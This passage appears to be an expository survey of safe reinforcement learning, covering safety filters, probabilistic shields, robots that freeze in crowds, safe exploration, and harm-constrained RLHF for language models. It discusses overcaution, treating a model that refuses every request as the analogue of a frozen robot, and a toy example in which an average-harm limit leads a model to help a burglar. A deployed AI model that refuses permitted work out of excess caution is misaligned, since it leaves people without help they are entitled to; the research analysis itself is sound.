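The experiments used Safety Gymnasium's Car robot. In the Goal task, the robot had to reach a fixed goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding square wall. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. The researchers trained SAC behind two different filters, with five seeds each, and compared both with CPO and unfiltered SAC. Unfiltered SAC had no cost limit, but its episode ended as soon as it violated the constraint, so it lost all later reward.

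Both filters could override the policy with a fallback policy that reinforcement learning had trained to avoid failure. They judged proposals differently:

- The value-based filter used a neural network's estimate of whether the situation was still safe.
- The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It accepted the action only if the car came almost to a standstill without a violation.

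The agent with the rollout filter committed no violations in either task during training. The agent with the value filter committed some because the filter's network made errors, but fewer than CPO or unfiltered SAC. On Goal, both filtered agents and unfiltered SAC reached about the same return. CPO had a much lower return after the shared budget of 100,000 steps, but it caught up when trained to convergence. On Circle, where the budget was 150,000 steps, the agent with the rollout filter learned fastest and finished with a clearly higher return than all the others. A filter cannot raise the best achievable return, so unfiltered SAC must have trained less well on that task.

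The learning speeds, however, exclude the fallback policy's training, which took 2 million steps, 20 times the Goal budget and 13 times the Circle budget. The comparison also omits any failures during that training. One filter can serve many tasks with the same robot and hazards, so those tasks can share the training. The team also tuned the value filter's threshold for each task, choosing the setting with the highest return and fewest violations. CPO's networks had 64 neurons per layer and SAC's had 256, although the paper describes model capacity as identical.

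The Car robot suits the rollout filter unusually well because a stationary car among fixed obstacles is safe forever, whereas an aeroplane has no such state. The filter also relied on a simulation that matched the test environment exactly, which is not possible for a real vehicle.

Neither task seems to involve much conflict between reward and safety. The circle lies inside the wall, so the most rewarding path never has to cross it. On Goal, Oh and colleagues note that the shortest path often avoids every obstacle without any intervention. Going around a pillar also loses little reward, because the reward depends mainly on progress towards the goal. The experiments therefore support the theorem's claim about enforcement, but safety in these tasks probably required almost no loss of reward anyway.

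### Filters that are too strict

Suppose the braking car's filter is designed for a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, half the true value. At a distance $D$ from the obstacle, a filter designed for deceleration $b$ allows a speed of at most $\sqrt{2bD}$. At 40 metres, the underestimate lowers the allowed speed from 20 to 14.1 metres per second. A car that drives at the limit all the way to the obstacle then takes 5.7 seconds to cover the last 40 metres instead of 4.

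Perfect training cannot recover this time. The third step of the proof still works for a stricter filter, as long as the filter always leaves some safe action available, but the maximum on the right is now over the permitted actions only. The agent therefore converges to the best return the filter permits. The difference between that return and the best safe return is safe-set loss.

Overestimating the deceleration leads to collisions. If the filter uses a value of 10 metres per second squared, it allows a speed of 28.3 metres per second at 40 metres from the obstacle, and the car hits the obstacle at 20 metres per second even with full braking. Engineers who are unsure of the true value have good reason to assume a low one and accept some lost return.

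Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, find this kind of caution throughout the methods they survey. It comes from worst-case bounds on how fast the system can change, from dividing a continuous space into cells, and from allowances for errors in learned models. The most common filter in their survey solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies a control barrier condition, such as the rule that the car's speed may not exceed $\mu$ times its distance.

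Sometimes no action satisfies the condition, so the optimisation problem has no solution. With $\mu = 0.3$, for example, the rule can require a car that is 67 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 metres per second to brake harder than it is able to, even though it could easily stop in time.

Engineers often deal with this by adding a slack variable $\delta$, which lets the filter break the condition at a price. If the policy proposes no braking and the rule requires a deceleration of 4, a filter with slack chooses the braking $u$ that solves

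$$\min_{u,\,\delta \ge 0} \; u^2 + p\,\delta^2 \quad \text{subject to } u \ge 4 - \delta$$

The solution is $u = 4p/(1+p)$. With a penalty weight $p$ of 100, the car brakes at 3.96, which is almost enough, but with $p = 1$ it brakes at only 2. Slack therefore weakens the constraint even where the car could have satisfied it. Kushwaha and Biron warn that engineers usually choose the penalty weight by trial and error, and that slack can hide errors in the model. They reserve strict constraints for cases where a single violation would be catastrophic.

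The review also reports that barrier filters reduced the number of samples needed to reach a safety threshold by 30 to 60 per cent on pendulum and car-following tasks. It ranks strict filters below methods that learn a safety condition together with the policy, based on final performance under a fixed number of samples. This ranking is consistent with the theorem, because the surveyed filters are imperfect and the training runs are finite. It is also weak evidence, because the review says the surveyed papers' numbers generally cannot be compared directly.

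### Training with and without the filter

The theorem applies to an agent trained with the filter in place. If engineers add the filter only after training, the policy may keep outputting actions that the filter rejects. The robot can then chatter, moving back and forth as the policy drives it towards the limit and the filter drives it back.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured how much this reduces a simulated quadrotor's return. The drone had to fly a figure of eight in 5 seconds while staying within limits on position, speed and tilt. Unlike Oh and colleagues' tasks, this one has a clear conflict between reward and safety. The path is slightly larger than the permitted area, and if motion along its longest axis follows a sine curve, the top speed is about 2.5 metres per second, above the limit of 2.

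Their filter used a model of the drone to plan 20 steps ahead, or 0.4 seconds. It made the smallest change to the proposed action that still let the drone reach a region known to be safe. The team changed PPO's training in three ways:

- The filter corrected actions during training.
- The agent lost reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction, with weight $\alpha$.
- Every episode started from a state that the filter had certified as safe.

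The comparison agents trained without any of these changes, but some lost a fixed reward $\beta$ for each step that violated a constraint. The maximum return was 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, $\beta = 0$ | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Standard, $\beta = 0.01$ | 208.3 | 229.0 | 78.0% |
| Standard, $\beta = 0.1$ | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
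| Standard, $\beta = 1$ | 199.1 | 206.8 | 74.5% |
| Filtered, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filtered, $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filtered, $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filtered, $\alpha = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

Adding the filter to the standard agent with no penalty lowered its return by 10 per cent, from 222.1 to 200.2. Training with the filter raised the filtered return to 214.1, so more than half of the drop came from training the agent without the filter. The best filtered return was still 7 per cent below the best return without a filter, which came from an agent that broke the limits. The constraint, the filter's caution and imperfect training could all contribute to this gap.

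A simple penalty for violations achieved much of the same improvement. The standard agent with $\beta = 0.1$ had a filtered return of 210.3, less than 2 per cent below the best result, with standard deviations of about 14. The clearer advantage of training with the filter was fewer violations during training. The few that remained occurred because the team had softened the filter's constraints so that it could always find a solution.

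Agents trained with the filter and a small correction penalty depended on the filter. Without it, the return of the agent with $\alpha = 1$ fell from 214.1 to 31.2. The theorem does not cover this case, because it requires the same filter at deployment. With $\alpha = 10$, the return was the same with and without the filter, but the agent still broke the constraints without it.

In theory, the correction penalty need not change the best return behind a perfect filter, because the agent can always propose the safe action itself. The penalty can still help training. If a car's filter turns two different dangerous proposals into the same full braking, both earn the same reward, and the agent cannot learn which was closer to safe. A penalty on the size of the correction distinguishes them. But at $\alpha = 100$ the filtered return fell to 202.4, presumably because the penalty outweighed the task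 reward during training.

Another way to handle such corrections is to change where the filter sits in the learning problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements. If the filter is part of the environment, as in the theorem, the agent learns a policy that may propose unsafe actions. If it is part of the policy, the learned policy gives unsafe actions zero probability.

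With all three changes and $\alpha = 1$, the quadrotor agent needed 40% as many steps as the standard agent to pass a return of 200. Each step took five times as long because the filter had to solve its planning problem, so training in simulation took about twice as much computing time. On a real robot, where each step takes time and risks damage, needing fewer steps matters more.

The team also trained agents in simulation and then flew a real drone along a flat figure of eight, five times per agent. The maximum return was 375. With the filter on, the standard agents earned 263.5 without a penalty and 311.7 with $\beta = 1$, and the agent trained with the filter at $\alpha = 1$ earned 316.1. The model's errors were larger than in the first experiment and required a more cautious filter, which Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest is why training with the filter helped more this time. They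 set the assumed error bound at 0.05, well below the largest measured error of 0.13, because they regarded the extreme values as outliers. A bound of 0.13 would have given a stronger guarantee and an even more cautious filter.

### Shields that allow a small risk

In problems with finitely many states, researchers often call a filter a shield and compute it from a model of the environment. A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to failure. If the designer accepts a small probability of failure instead, a perfect filter may no longer exist.

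*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves with a small example that a shield cannot always enforce a limit on the probability of failure and still permit every policy that meets the limit. An agent moves at random to one of two rooms, each with probability 0.5. Both rooms have a safe action and an action that certainly leads to failure, and the overall probability of failure must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one room meets this limit, but a policy that takes it in both rooms always fails. The shield's decision depends only on the room the agent has entered, so to permit both acceptable policies it must allow the dangerous action in both rooms, which also permits the policy that always fails.

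When no risk is allowed, this conflict disappears, and the classical shield permits every safe policy. Oh and colleagues can therefore assume a perfect filter for a constraint that forbids failure completely.

For a positive limit, Heck and colleagues built shields that guarantee the limit is met, adding permitted choices one at a time until no more could be added without losing that guarantee. They tested these shields on agents that had learned to maximise reward without regard to safety. The table gives the share of the agents' choices that a shield allowed.

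| Task | Failure risk without a shield | No risk allowed | Risk up to 5% | Risk up to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 2% | 2% | 97% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77% | 85% | 91% |
| Drone delivery, small | 24.0% | 21% | 26% | 66% |
| Drone delivery, large | 91.2% | 16% | 26% | 74% |

Allowing 5 per cent risk permitted only a few more choices, but allowing 20 per cent permitted many more in three of the four tasks. The corridor agent's risk was below 20 per cent, so an ideal shield set at that limit would have allowed everything it did. These shares do not measure lost return, because an agent that trains behind a shield may find another way to earn the same reward.

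The difficulty with the two rooms also disappears if the agent states in advance how it will divide the risk. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add the remaining permitted probability of failure, $q$, to the state. With each action, the agent also chooses a new value $q'$ for every possible next state, subject to

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q'(s') \le q, \qquad q'(s') \ge \beta(s')$$

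where $\beta(s')$ is the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from $s'$. In the two-room example, the agent can assign a risk of 1 to the first room and 0 to the second. The average is 0.5, so the shield can allow the dangerous action in the first room and block it in the second.

The paper proves that every policy that depends only on this extended state respects the limit, and that the best such policy is also optimal for the original constrained problem. If the algorithm has only an upper bound on $\beta$, the return approaches the optimal return as the bound tightens, provided some policy keeps the risk strictly below the limit. Like Oh and colleagues' theorem, this result concerns the best return under the given constraint. Both the proof and the method require known probabilities for the safety-relevant transitions.

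The team trained PPO behind the shield with risk limits between 0.1 and 5 per cent. In four grid tasks, where reaching a target earned 1, the shielded agent's return reached 1 or nearly 1 and every policy stayed within the limit. It learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO in most tasks and much more slowly in the two Bridge Crossing tasks, where the direct route runs beside lava and the shielded agent has to find another way to a target with the same reward.

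In a media-streaming task, by contrast, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that the shielded agent improved but its expected return stayed below zero. The agent lost 1 point for each step with an empty data buffer, and the constraint allowed only a 0.1 per cent chance of using the fast mode in more than half of the 40 steps. The fast mode adds 0.9 packets per step on average, the slow mode adds 0.1, and 0.7 leave. Using the fast mode half the time therefore adds only 0.5 packets per step, and the buffer tends to run down. Some of the loss comes from the constraint, because constant use of the fast mode would fill the buffer faster than it empties.

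CPO and PPO-Lagrangian seemed to learn the constraint, but they had lower returns than the shielded agent in every task. Since the shielded agent met the same constraint, the other two methods' shortfall came from training, not from the constraint itself.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent has to estimate them while it learns. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) computes the shield from these estimates, which requires deciding when to recompute it and how to balance exploration against safety. If an early estimate overstates a danger, the shield may block the actions that would correct the estimate, and the agent keeps losing return. If the estimate understates the danger, the shield allows more risk than the limit permits.

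## Robots and agents that stop moving

A safety filter that underestimates a car's braking power makes the car drive too slowly, and enough caution of this kind makes an agent stop altogether. The best-known example is robots in crowds. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a "freezing robot" problem in path planners, the programs that choose where a robot goes. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres.

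### A corridor that closes in one second

Many planners forecast each pedestrian separately, and each forecast becomes less certain the further ahead it looks. Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide meets two people walking side by side towards it in a corridor 4 metres wide. They are 1 metre and 3 metres from the left wall. The standard deviation of each person's sideways position is $0.2\sqrt{t}$ metres after $t$ seconds. The planner keeps the robot out of a zone around each person that extends 0.3 metres, half a person's width, plus two standard deviations to either side. The gap between the two zones is then

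$$2 - 2\,(0.3 + 0.4\sqrt{t}) = 1.4 - 0.8\sqrt{t} \;\text{ metres}$$

The gap shrinks from 1.4 to 0.6 metres in one second, after which the robot no longer fits. The gaps along the walls become too narrow in less than a tenth of a second.

| Seconds until they meet | Standard deviation | Gap between the zones | Collision probability in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 m | 1.00 m | 0.006% |
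| 1 | 0.20 m | 0.60 m | 4.5% |
| 2 | 0.28 m | 0.27 m | 15% |
| 4 | 0.40 m | none | 29% |

The last column gives the probability that at least one of the two people moves into the robot's path, assuming their movements are independent and normally distributed. The planner's rule allows a risk of about 4.5 per cent but still blocks the robot after one second. An almost-sure constraint never leaves a gap, for the same reason that the car with normally distributed braking errors had no feasible start.

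### Freezing with perfect forecasts

One remedy is to make the forecasts less uncertain. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes an earlier method that keeps the uncertainty at the level of the measurement error, because the robot will observe people again and replan before it reaches them. With the standard deviation fixed at 0.1 metres, the gap in the corridor stays 1 metre wide and the robot gets through.

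Trautman argues that this works only up to a certain crowd density. If four people walk abreast down the same corridor, at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 metres from the left wall, the gaps between them are 0.4 metres. The robot does not fit, even if the planner knows exactly where everyone will walk.

Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, reproduce a more general version of the argument. The average cost of robot paths chosen with full knowledge of everyone's future movements is a lower bound for any planner without that knowledge. In a crowded enough space, even this lower bound is very high, so the best possible planner freezes too.

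People make room for each other, but the argument assumes that they walk the same way whatever the robot does. If the two people in the middle of the corridor each moved 0.1 metres outwards, the robot would fit between them. A planner that doesn't account for this rules out a path that may be safe. In such cases, the return lost to freezing is safe-set loss caused by a wrong model of people.

### Predicting that people will make room

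Trautman and Krause's remedy is to forecast the robot and the people together. Let $f^R$ be the robot's trajectory, $f^1, \dots, f^n$ the trajectories of $n$ people, and $z$ the observations so far. In the version in Trautman's thesis, the joint forecast is

$$p(f^R, f^1, \dots, f^n \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_{i} p(f^i \mid z) \prod_{i<j} \prod_{t} \Big(1 - \alpha\, e^{-d_{ij}(t)^2/(2h^2)}\Big)$$

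The first product contains the separate forecasts, including one for the robot. The remaining factors lower the probability of any combination in which two trajectories come close, where $d_{ij}(t)$ is the distance between them at time $t$. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With $\alpha = 0.99$, two trajectories that meet at the same point get a factor of 0.01 for that moment. At a distance of $h$ the factor is 0.40, and at $3h$ it is 0.99, which has almost no effect.

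The planner looks for the most probable combination of trajectories for the robot and the people around it, which may be one in which two people step apart and the robot passes between them. The robot takes the first step of its own trajectory, observes the people again and repeats the process. If someone does not step aside, the new observations eventually outweigh the expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes around. Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that everyone gives way to the robot, because it would make the robot aggressive.

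This forecast makes collisions improbable but not impossible, so it does not enforce an almost-sure constraint. The robot acts on the most probable outcome, so the method avoids freezing partly by accepting some risk.

### Trials in a cafeteria

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, reports 488 runs of a wheeled robot in a university cafeteria. On each run, the robot had to travel 6 metres through the crowd while overhead cameras tracked the people. An operator stopped the robot if it came within 1 metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The team counted the stopped runs as unsafe.

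| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts | 126 | 63% |
| Joint forecast, one destination per person | 89 | 28% |
| Joint forecast, several possible destinations | 108 | 19% |

These percentages exaggerate the benefit of the joint forecast, because the planner with separate forecasts faced denser crowds on average. Going by the paper's results for each density, the two joint planners would have had unsafe rates of about 42 and 32 per cent if they had faced the same mix of densities as that planner. The better one would still have halved that planner's rate, but all five of its runs above 0.8 people per square metre were unsafe.

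The planner with separate forecasts often failed because it found no safe path through the crowd and crept along the walls, which the robot could not steer precisely enough to avoid.

A fourth planner drove straight towards the goal at the highest speed it predicted to be safe, up to 0.3 metres per second. It never needed an emergency stop, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward and waited for the crowd to thin. People steering the robot by remote control also never needed an emergency stop, and they did better than every planner at all densities.

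### How often learned policies freeze

Studies of learned navigation usually report the timeout rate, the share of episodes that run out of time before the robot reaches its goal or collides. *HiCrowd* (2026) also reports a freezing frequency, the percentage of time steps in which the robot's speed is zero. The two measures can differ widely. A robot that waits for a group to pass and then reaches its goal has a positive freezing frequency but no timeout, and a robot that wanders around a crowd can time out without standing still.

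*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of the second kind. A rule-based robot, which moves as if people repelled it, timed out in 63 per cent of episodes. But it travelled an average of 35 metres per episode, further than any other robot in that test, so standing still probably didn't cause most of its timeouts.

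Yao and colleagues trained their own robot with PPO-Lagrangian in a simulated 12-by-12-metre area with 20 people. The robot's cost measures how far it intrudes into zones around each person's current position and predicted next two positions. The zones around predicted positions grow when recent predictions have been wrong, so that they cover the person's true position about 90 per cent of the time. The constraint limits the average total cost per episode. The team varied this limit and tested each policy on 1,250 episodes.

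| Cost limit | Success | Collisions | Timeouts | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 93.8% | 6.2% | 0% | 13.0 s |
| 0.8 | 94.6% | 5.4% | 0% | 13.6 s |
| 0.6 | 96.7% | 3.0% | 0.24% | 16.2 s |
| 0.4 | 97.0% | 2.8% | 0.24% | 18.5 s |

Lowering the limit from 1.2 to 0.4 more than halved the collision rate and made successful trips 43 per cent longer. Only three episodes timed out at the lowest limit, so the safer robot took detours rather than freezing. But the crowd was sparse, at 0.14 people per square metre, about a quarter of the density at which the cautious planner in the cafeteria stopped. Yao and colleagues recommend the lowest limit at which training still converges, and do not report results for a limit of zero.

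They also tested the effect of relying on people to cooperate. A policy trained among simulated people who avoided the robot collided in 50 per cent of episodes when people ignored it. A policy trained among people who ignored the robot collided in 2.9 per cent of episodes when people ignored it and 0.08 per cent when they avoided it. This second policy did not freeze in the sparse crowd tested, even though it was trained to expect that nobody would make room.

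Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, studied much denser crowds. They trained a robot among 11 to 16 people in a 3-by-3-metre area and tested it with up to 21, or 2.3 people per square metre. The reward penalised the robot for coming close to people, and there was no cost constraint. The penalty for each person shrank as more people surrounded the robot, because otherwise the total in a dense crowd could have outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

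The robot reached its goal in more than 98 per cent of episodes at every density, and its speed was close to zero in less than 1 per cent of time steps. It reached the goal without a collision in 96 per cent of episodes with 11 people and 86 per cent with 21. With 21 people, it therefore reached its goal but hit someone on the way in about one episode in eight. With ORCA, a standard rule-based method in which each party takes half the responsibility for avoiding a collision, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 75 per cent of episodes with 21 people, and it froze more often as density rose.

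In *TASC* (Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026), a simulated service robot crossed a room 10 metres square. It timed out in fewer than 0.5 per cent of episodes, but its rate of collisions with people rose from 4.5 per cent with five people to 17.4 per cent with ten. The reward helps explain both results. Reaching the goal earns 50, while a collision and a timeout each cost 50. If the robot succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise collides, these final rewards average

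$$50p - 50(1-p) = 100p - 50$$

This is more than the −50 for a timeout whenever $p$ is above zero, so the final rewards favour an attempt over waiting for a timeout, however dangerous it is to try. Malmir and colleagues attribute the low timeout rate partly to this reward and do not consider it a target for real robots.

None of these three learned policies was trained under a state-wise constraint. They rarely froze, but they had collisions that such a constraint would forbid, so their freezing rates are not evidence of how often a strictly constrained robot would freeze.

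### Treating untried states as unsafe

An agent can also freeze in an empty world if it doesn't know which places are safe. Suppose a Mars rover has no map and tips over on slopes steeper than 30 degrees. If it treats every place it has not visited as unsafe, it never leaves its landing site. More training time does not help, because the rover never gathers evidence that other places are safe.

The rover cannot move without an assumption that connects unvisited places to visited ones. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) assumes that nearby states have similar safety values. The method starts from a few states known to be safe and models the unknown safety values with a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate and an error margin for every state.

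A simplified version of the rover's problem shows how the safe region grows. In this version, the slope changes by at most 5 degrees per metre, measurements are accurate to within 2 degrees, and the rover moves between points 1 metre apart.

1. At the landing site the rover measures a slope of 20 degrees, so the true slope is at most 22. Every point within $(30 - 22)/5 = 1.6$ metres must be safe, which includes the neighbouring points.
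2. The rover drives to a neighbouring point and measures 15 degrees. The true slope there is at most 17, so every point within 2.6 metres is safe.
3. At another point the rover measures 26 degrees. Only points within 0.4 metres are certain to be safe, so the safe region does not grow from there.

Before the rover drives to a point, the method also checks that the rover can get there and back through states already known to be safe. Without this check, the rover might drive down into a crater with a flat floor and be unable to climb out.

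How far the rover gets depends on how quickly its designers assume the slope can change. If they allow for changes of up to 10 degrees per metre, the rover can certify only points within 0.8 metres from its first measurement. The nearest point it could move to is 1 metre away, so it stays where it landed. If the terrain is gentler than assumed, all the return the rover loses by staying there is safe-set loss.

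Some safe places remain out of reach even with a good assumption. The rover cannot visit a plateau if every route to it crosses a dangerous slope. It also avoids the floor of the crater, which is safe to stand on but has no safe way back. It cannot use a pass with a slope of 29 degrees either, because with an error margin of 2 degrees it can never be certain the pass is safe. More accurate measurements would let the rover use the pass, but it still could not reach the plateau safely.

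*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the agent's ability to return from the states it visits. Most exploration methods assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, but a rover that has tipped over can't. The paper's method considers only policies that keep recovery possible with a chosen probability, given the agent's beliefs about its environment, and selects among them for more exploration.

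This allows the rover to enter unknown terrain when a way back is probable enough, without having to prove each step safe. Moldovan and Abbeel call the exploration guaranteed safe but potentially suboptimal, because the efficient version of their algorithm searches only some of the policies that meet the requirement. Excluding the others is another source of safe-set loss. In their experiments, which included Martian terrain, the method still explored better than classical methods, whose agents can get stuck in places they cannot leave.

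### Telling freezing from justified caution

A robot waiting at the edge of a crowd may be frozen or may be right to wait. A simple check is to compare its return with that of a policy that does nothing. A robot that pauses for ten seconds and then delivers its parcel clearly scores higher. A robot that scores no higher is achieving nothing useful, and some cautious agents in Safety Gymnasium scored even lower than the do-nothing policy.

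An agent with a low score may still be doing as well as the constraint allows. Finding a policy that meets the same constraint and completes the task would show that the agent could have done better. In the cafeteria, human operators provided this comparison. They got the robot through crowds in which the cautious planner stood still, and they needed no emergency stops. Much of the planner's waiting was therefore unnecessary, although the operators could see more of the room than the planner's data covered. The operators found densities above 0.8 people per square metre extremely difficult, so caution is easier to justify there.

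In simulation, a researcher could instead replay an episode and search for a collision-free path with full knowledge of everyone's movements. If people do not react to the robot and no such path exists, waiting was justified, but finding a path is inconclusive. In the corridor, the middle is clear in 85 per cent of cases when the robot meets the two people after two seconds. The robot cannot know in advance which cases these are, so a rule that forbids all risk still requires it to wait.

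Whether waiting is justified also depends on whether standing still is safe. Malmir and colleagues tested this by adding a rule that stopped their trained robot's forward motion whenever the estimated time to a collision fell below a threshold. These are the results with ten people in the room.

| Stop if a collision is closer than | Success | Collisions with people | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
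| No rule | 78.8% | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 s | 79.8% | 16.4% | 0.5% |
| 1.0 s | 76.0% | 19.8% | 0.9% |
| 1.5 s | 68.0% | 25.2% | 4.1% |
| 2.0 s | 52.9% | 30.9% | 14.0% |

The most cautious rule nearly doubled the collision rate and made timeouts 35 times as common. The simulated people steered around the robot but did not slow down for it, so they often walked into it when it stopped. The policy had also been trained without the rule and could not adapt to it. Malmir and colleagues expect a temporary stop to be the safer kind of failure among real people, who are more likely to avoid a stationary robot.

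Whether a stationary robot satisfies the constraint depends on which contacts count as violations. If any contact counts, a robot among people who may walk into it has no feasible state, so even standing still does not satisfy the constraint. If only contact while the robot is moving counts, a robot that freezes will record no violations.

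## Language models constrained on every prompt

A language model that refuses every request is the counterpart of a frozen robot, because it produces neither harmful nor useful text. The state is the prompt plus the response so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The reward measures how helpful the finished response is, and the cost measures how harmful it is. A limit on harm can apply to the average over all prompts or to every response.

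### Safe RLHF limits average harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its responses. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. Annotators also labelled each response safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. The team used these data to train two neural networks that score responses, a reward model and a cost model. The cost model classifies a response as harmful if its cost is above zero and as safe if its cost is below zero.

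The paper begins with a strict constraint, $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every prompt $x$ and response $y$. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, Dai and colleagues replace it with a limit on the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

A positive $d$ adds a safety margin. As earlier sections showed, an average cost of zero rules out every violation only if no cost is negative. These costs can be negative, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones in the average.

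The team applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B. The share of responses that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53 to 2.5 per cent, while the model's helpfulness rating rose. But Alpaca-7B had not already been trained for helpfulness with reinforcement learning, so the result does not show how much more helpful it could have become without the limit.

### Two prompts and one average

Suppose that a model receives two prompts equally often and has two possible responses to each.

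| Prompt | Response | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I remove a wine stain? | Full answer | 6 | −4 |
| How do I remove a wine stain? | Vague, cautious answer | 3 | −10 |
| How do I break into my neighbour's house? | Instructions | 8 | 5 |
| How do I break into my neighbour's house? | Refusal | 1 | −6 |

If the average cost must not exceed zero, the best policy always gives the burglar instructions. It offsets their cost by giving the vague answer to one stain question in six, for an average reward of 6.75. If the limit applies to every response, the best policy answers the stain question fully and refuses to help the burglar, for an average reward of 3.5.

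The required loss of 3.25 comes entirely from refusing the burglar. The average reward on the stain question rises from 5.5 to 6. The model has become less helpful only if helping a burglar counts as helpful, as it does in Safe RLHF, where annotators rank helpfulness without regard to harm.

Tightening the average limit is a poor substitute for the strict one. In this example, the model first replaces every full answer about stains with a vague one, because that loses the least reward per unit of cost reduction. It stops giving the burglar instructions only when the average cost must be at most −8. The average reward is then 2, although 3.5 is possible without any harmful response.

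The effect of the average limit also depends on the mix of prompts. With two stain questions for every burglary question, the model can answer everything in full at an average cost of $(-4-4+5)/3 = -1$, so the limit no longer has any effect.

### Penalising only the harmful responses

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, replaces each negative cost with zero and maximises

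$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda \max\{C(x,y),\, 0\}\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $R$ is the reward. The last term, which is standard in RLHF, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to keep the new model $\pi$ close to the original one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

In the two-prompt example, neither answer about stains now incurs a penalty, so the full answer scores higher than the vague one at any $\lambda$. The model refuses to help the burglar once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.4. An ordinary Lagrangian penalty of $\lambda C$ also rewards the model for making safe responses safer, so the vague answer scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5.

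In practice, RePO uses cost to split each batch of responses into safe and unsafe ones. It trains on the safe responses for helpfulness alone and on the unsafe ones for both helpfulness and lower cost. The rectified cost is never negative, so the weight $\lambda$ can rise but never fall. Peng and colleagues therefore cap it.

The first test of RePO used prompts for which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF did not make the model safer on these prompts, but RePO did. By the end of training, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few with RePO.

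The main experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from the Safe RLHF project, and added a second model, Llama 3.2-3B. They also included SACPO, which trains first for helpfulness and then for safety under an average limit. The last column gives the share of responses that GPT-4o judged safe on a different set of prompts, mostly from other datasets.

| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
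|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.5 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.3 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.9 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.9 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.1 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.4 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO's helpfulness reward was higher than Safe RLHF's by 1.7 on Alpaca-7B and 1.4 on Llama, and more of its responses were safe. Safe RLHF's constraint is looser, so its lower reward must come from training rather than the constraint. On Llama, Safe RLHF's multiplier had a floor of 1, so the algorithm kept giving up reward for lower cost after it had met the limit. SACPO's reward on Llama was higher than RePO's, but its average cost of 4.1 exceeded even the average limit.

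Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the rectified penalty alone. However, for Alpaca-7B they used a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had released, and for Llama they used different learning rates for the two methods. Some of RePO's advantage may therefore come from tuning.

### A safety budget for each response

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, leave the model's weights unchanged and control how it generates text. Their method, InferenceGuard, tracks the remaining safety budget as Sauté RL does. It builds a response in blocks of 32 tokens:

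1. The model writes 128 candidate continuations.
2. The algorithm gives a large penalty to any candidate that has used up the budget. In one version, it also penalises candidates that a small trained network, the critic, expects to do so later.
3. It keeps the best quarter of the candidates and extends them.
4. If every candidate fails, it tries once more, avoiding tokens that the failed candidates used in the same positions.

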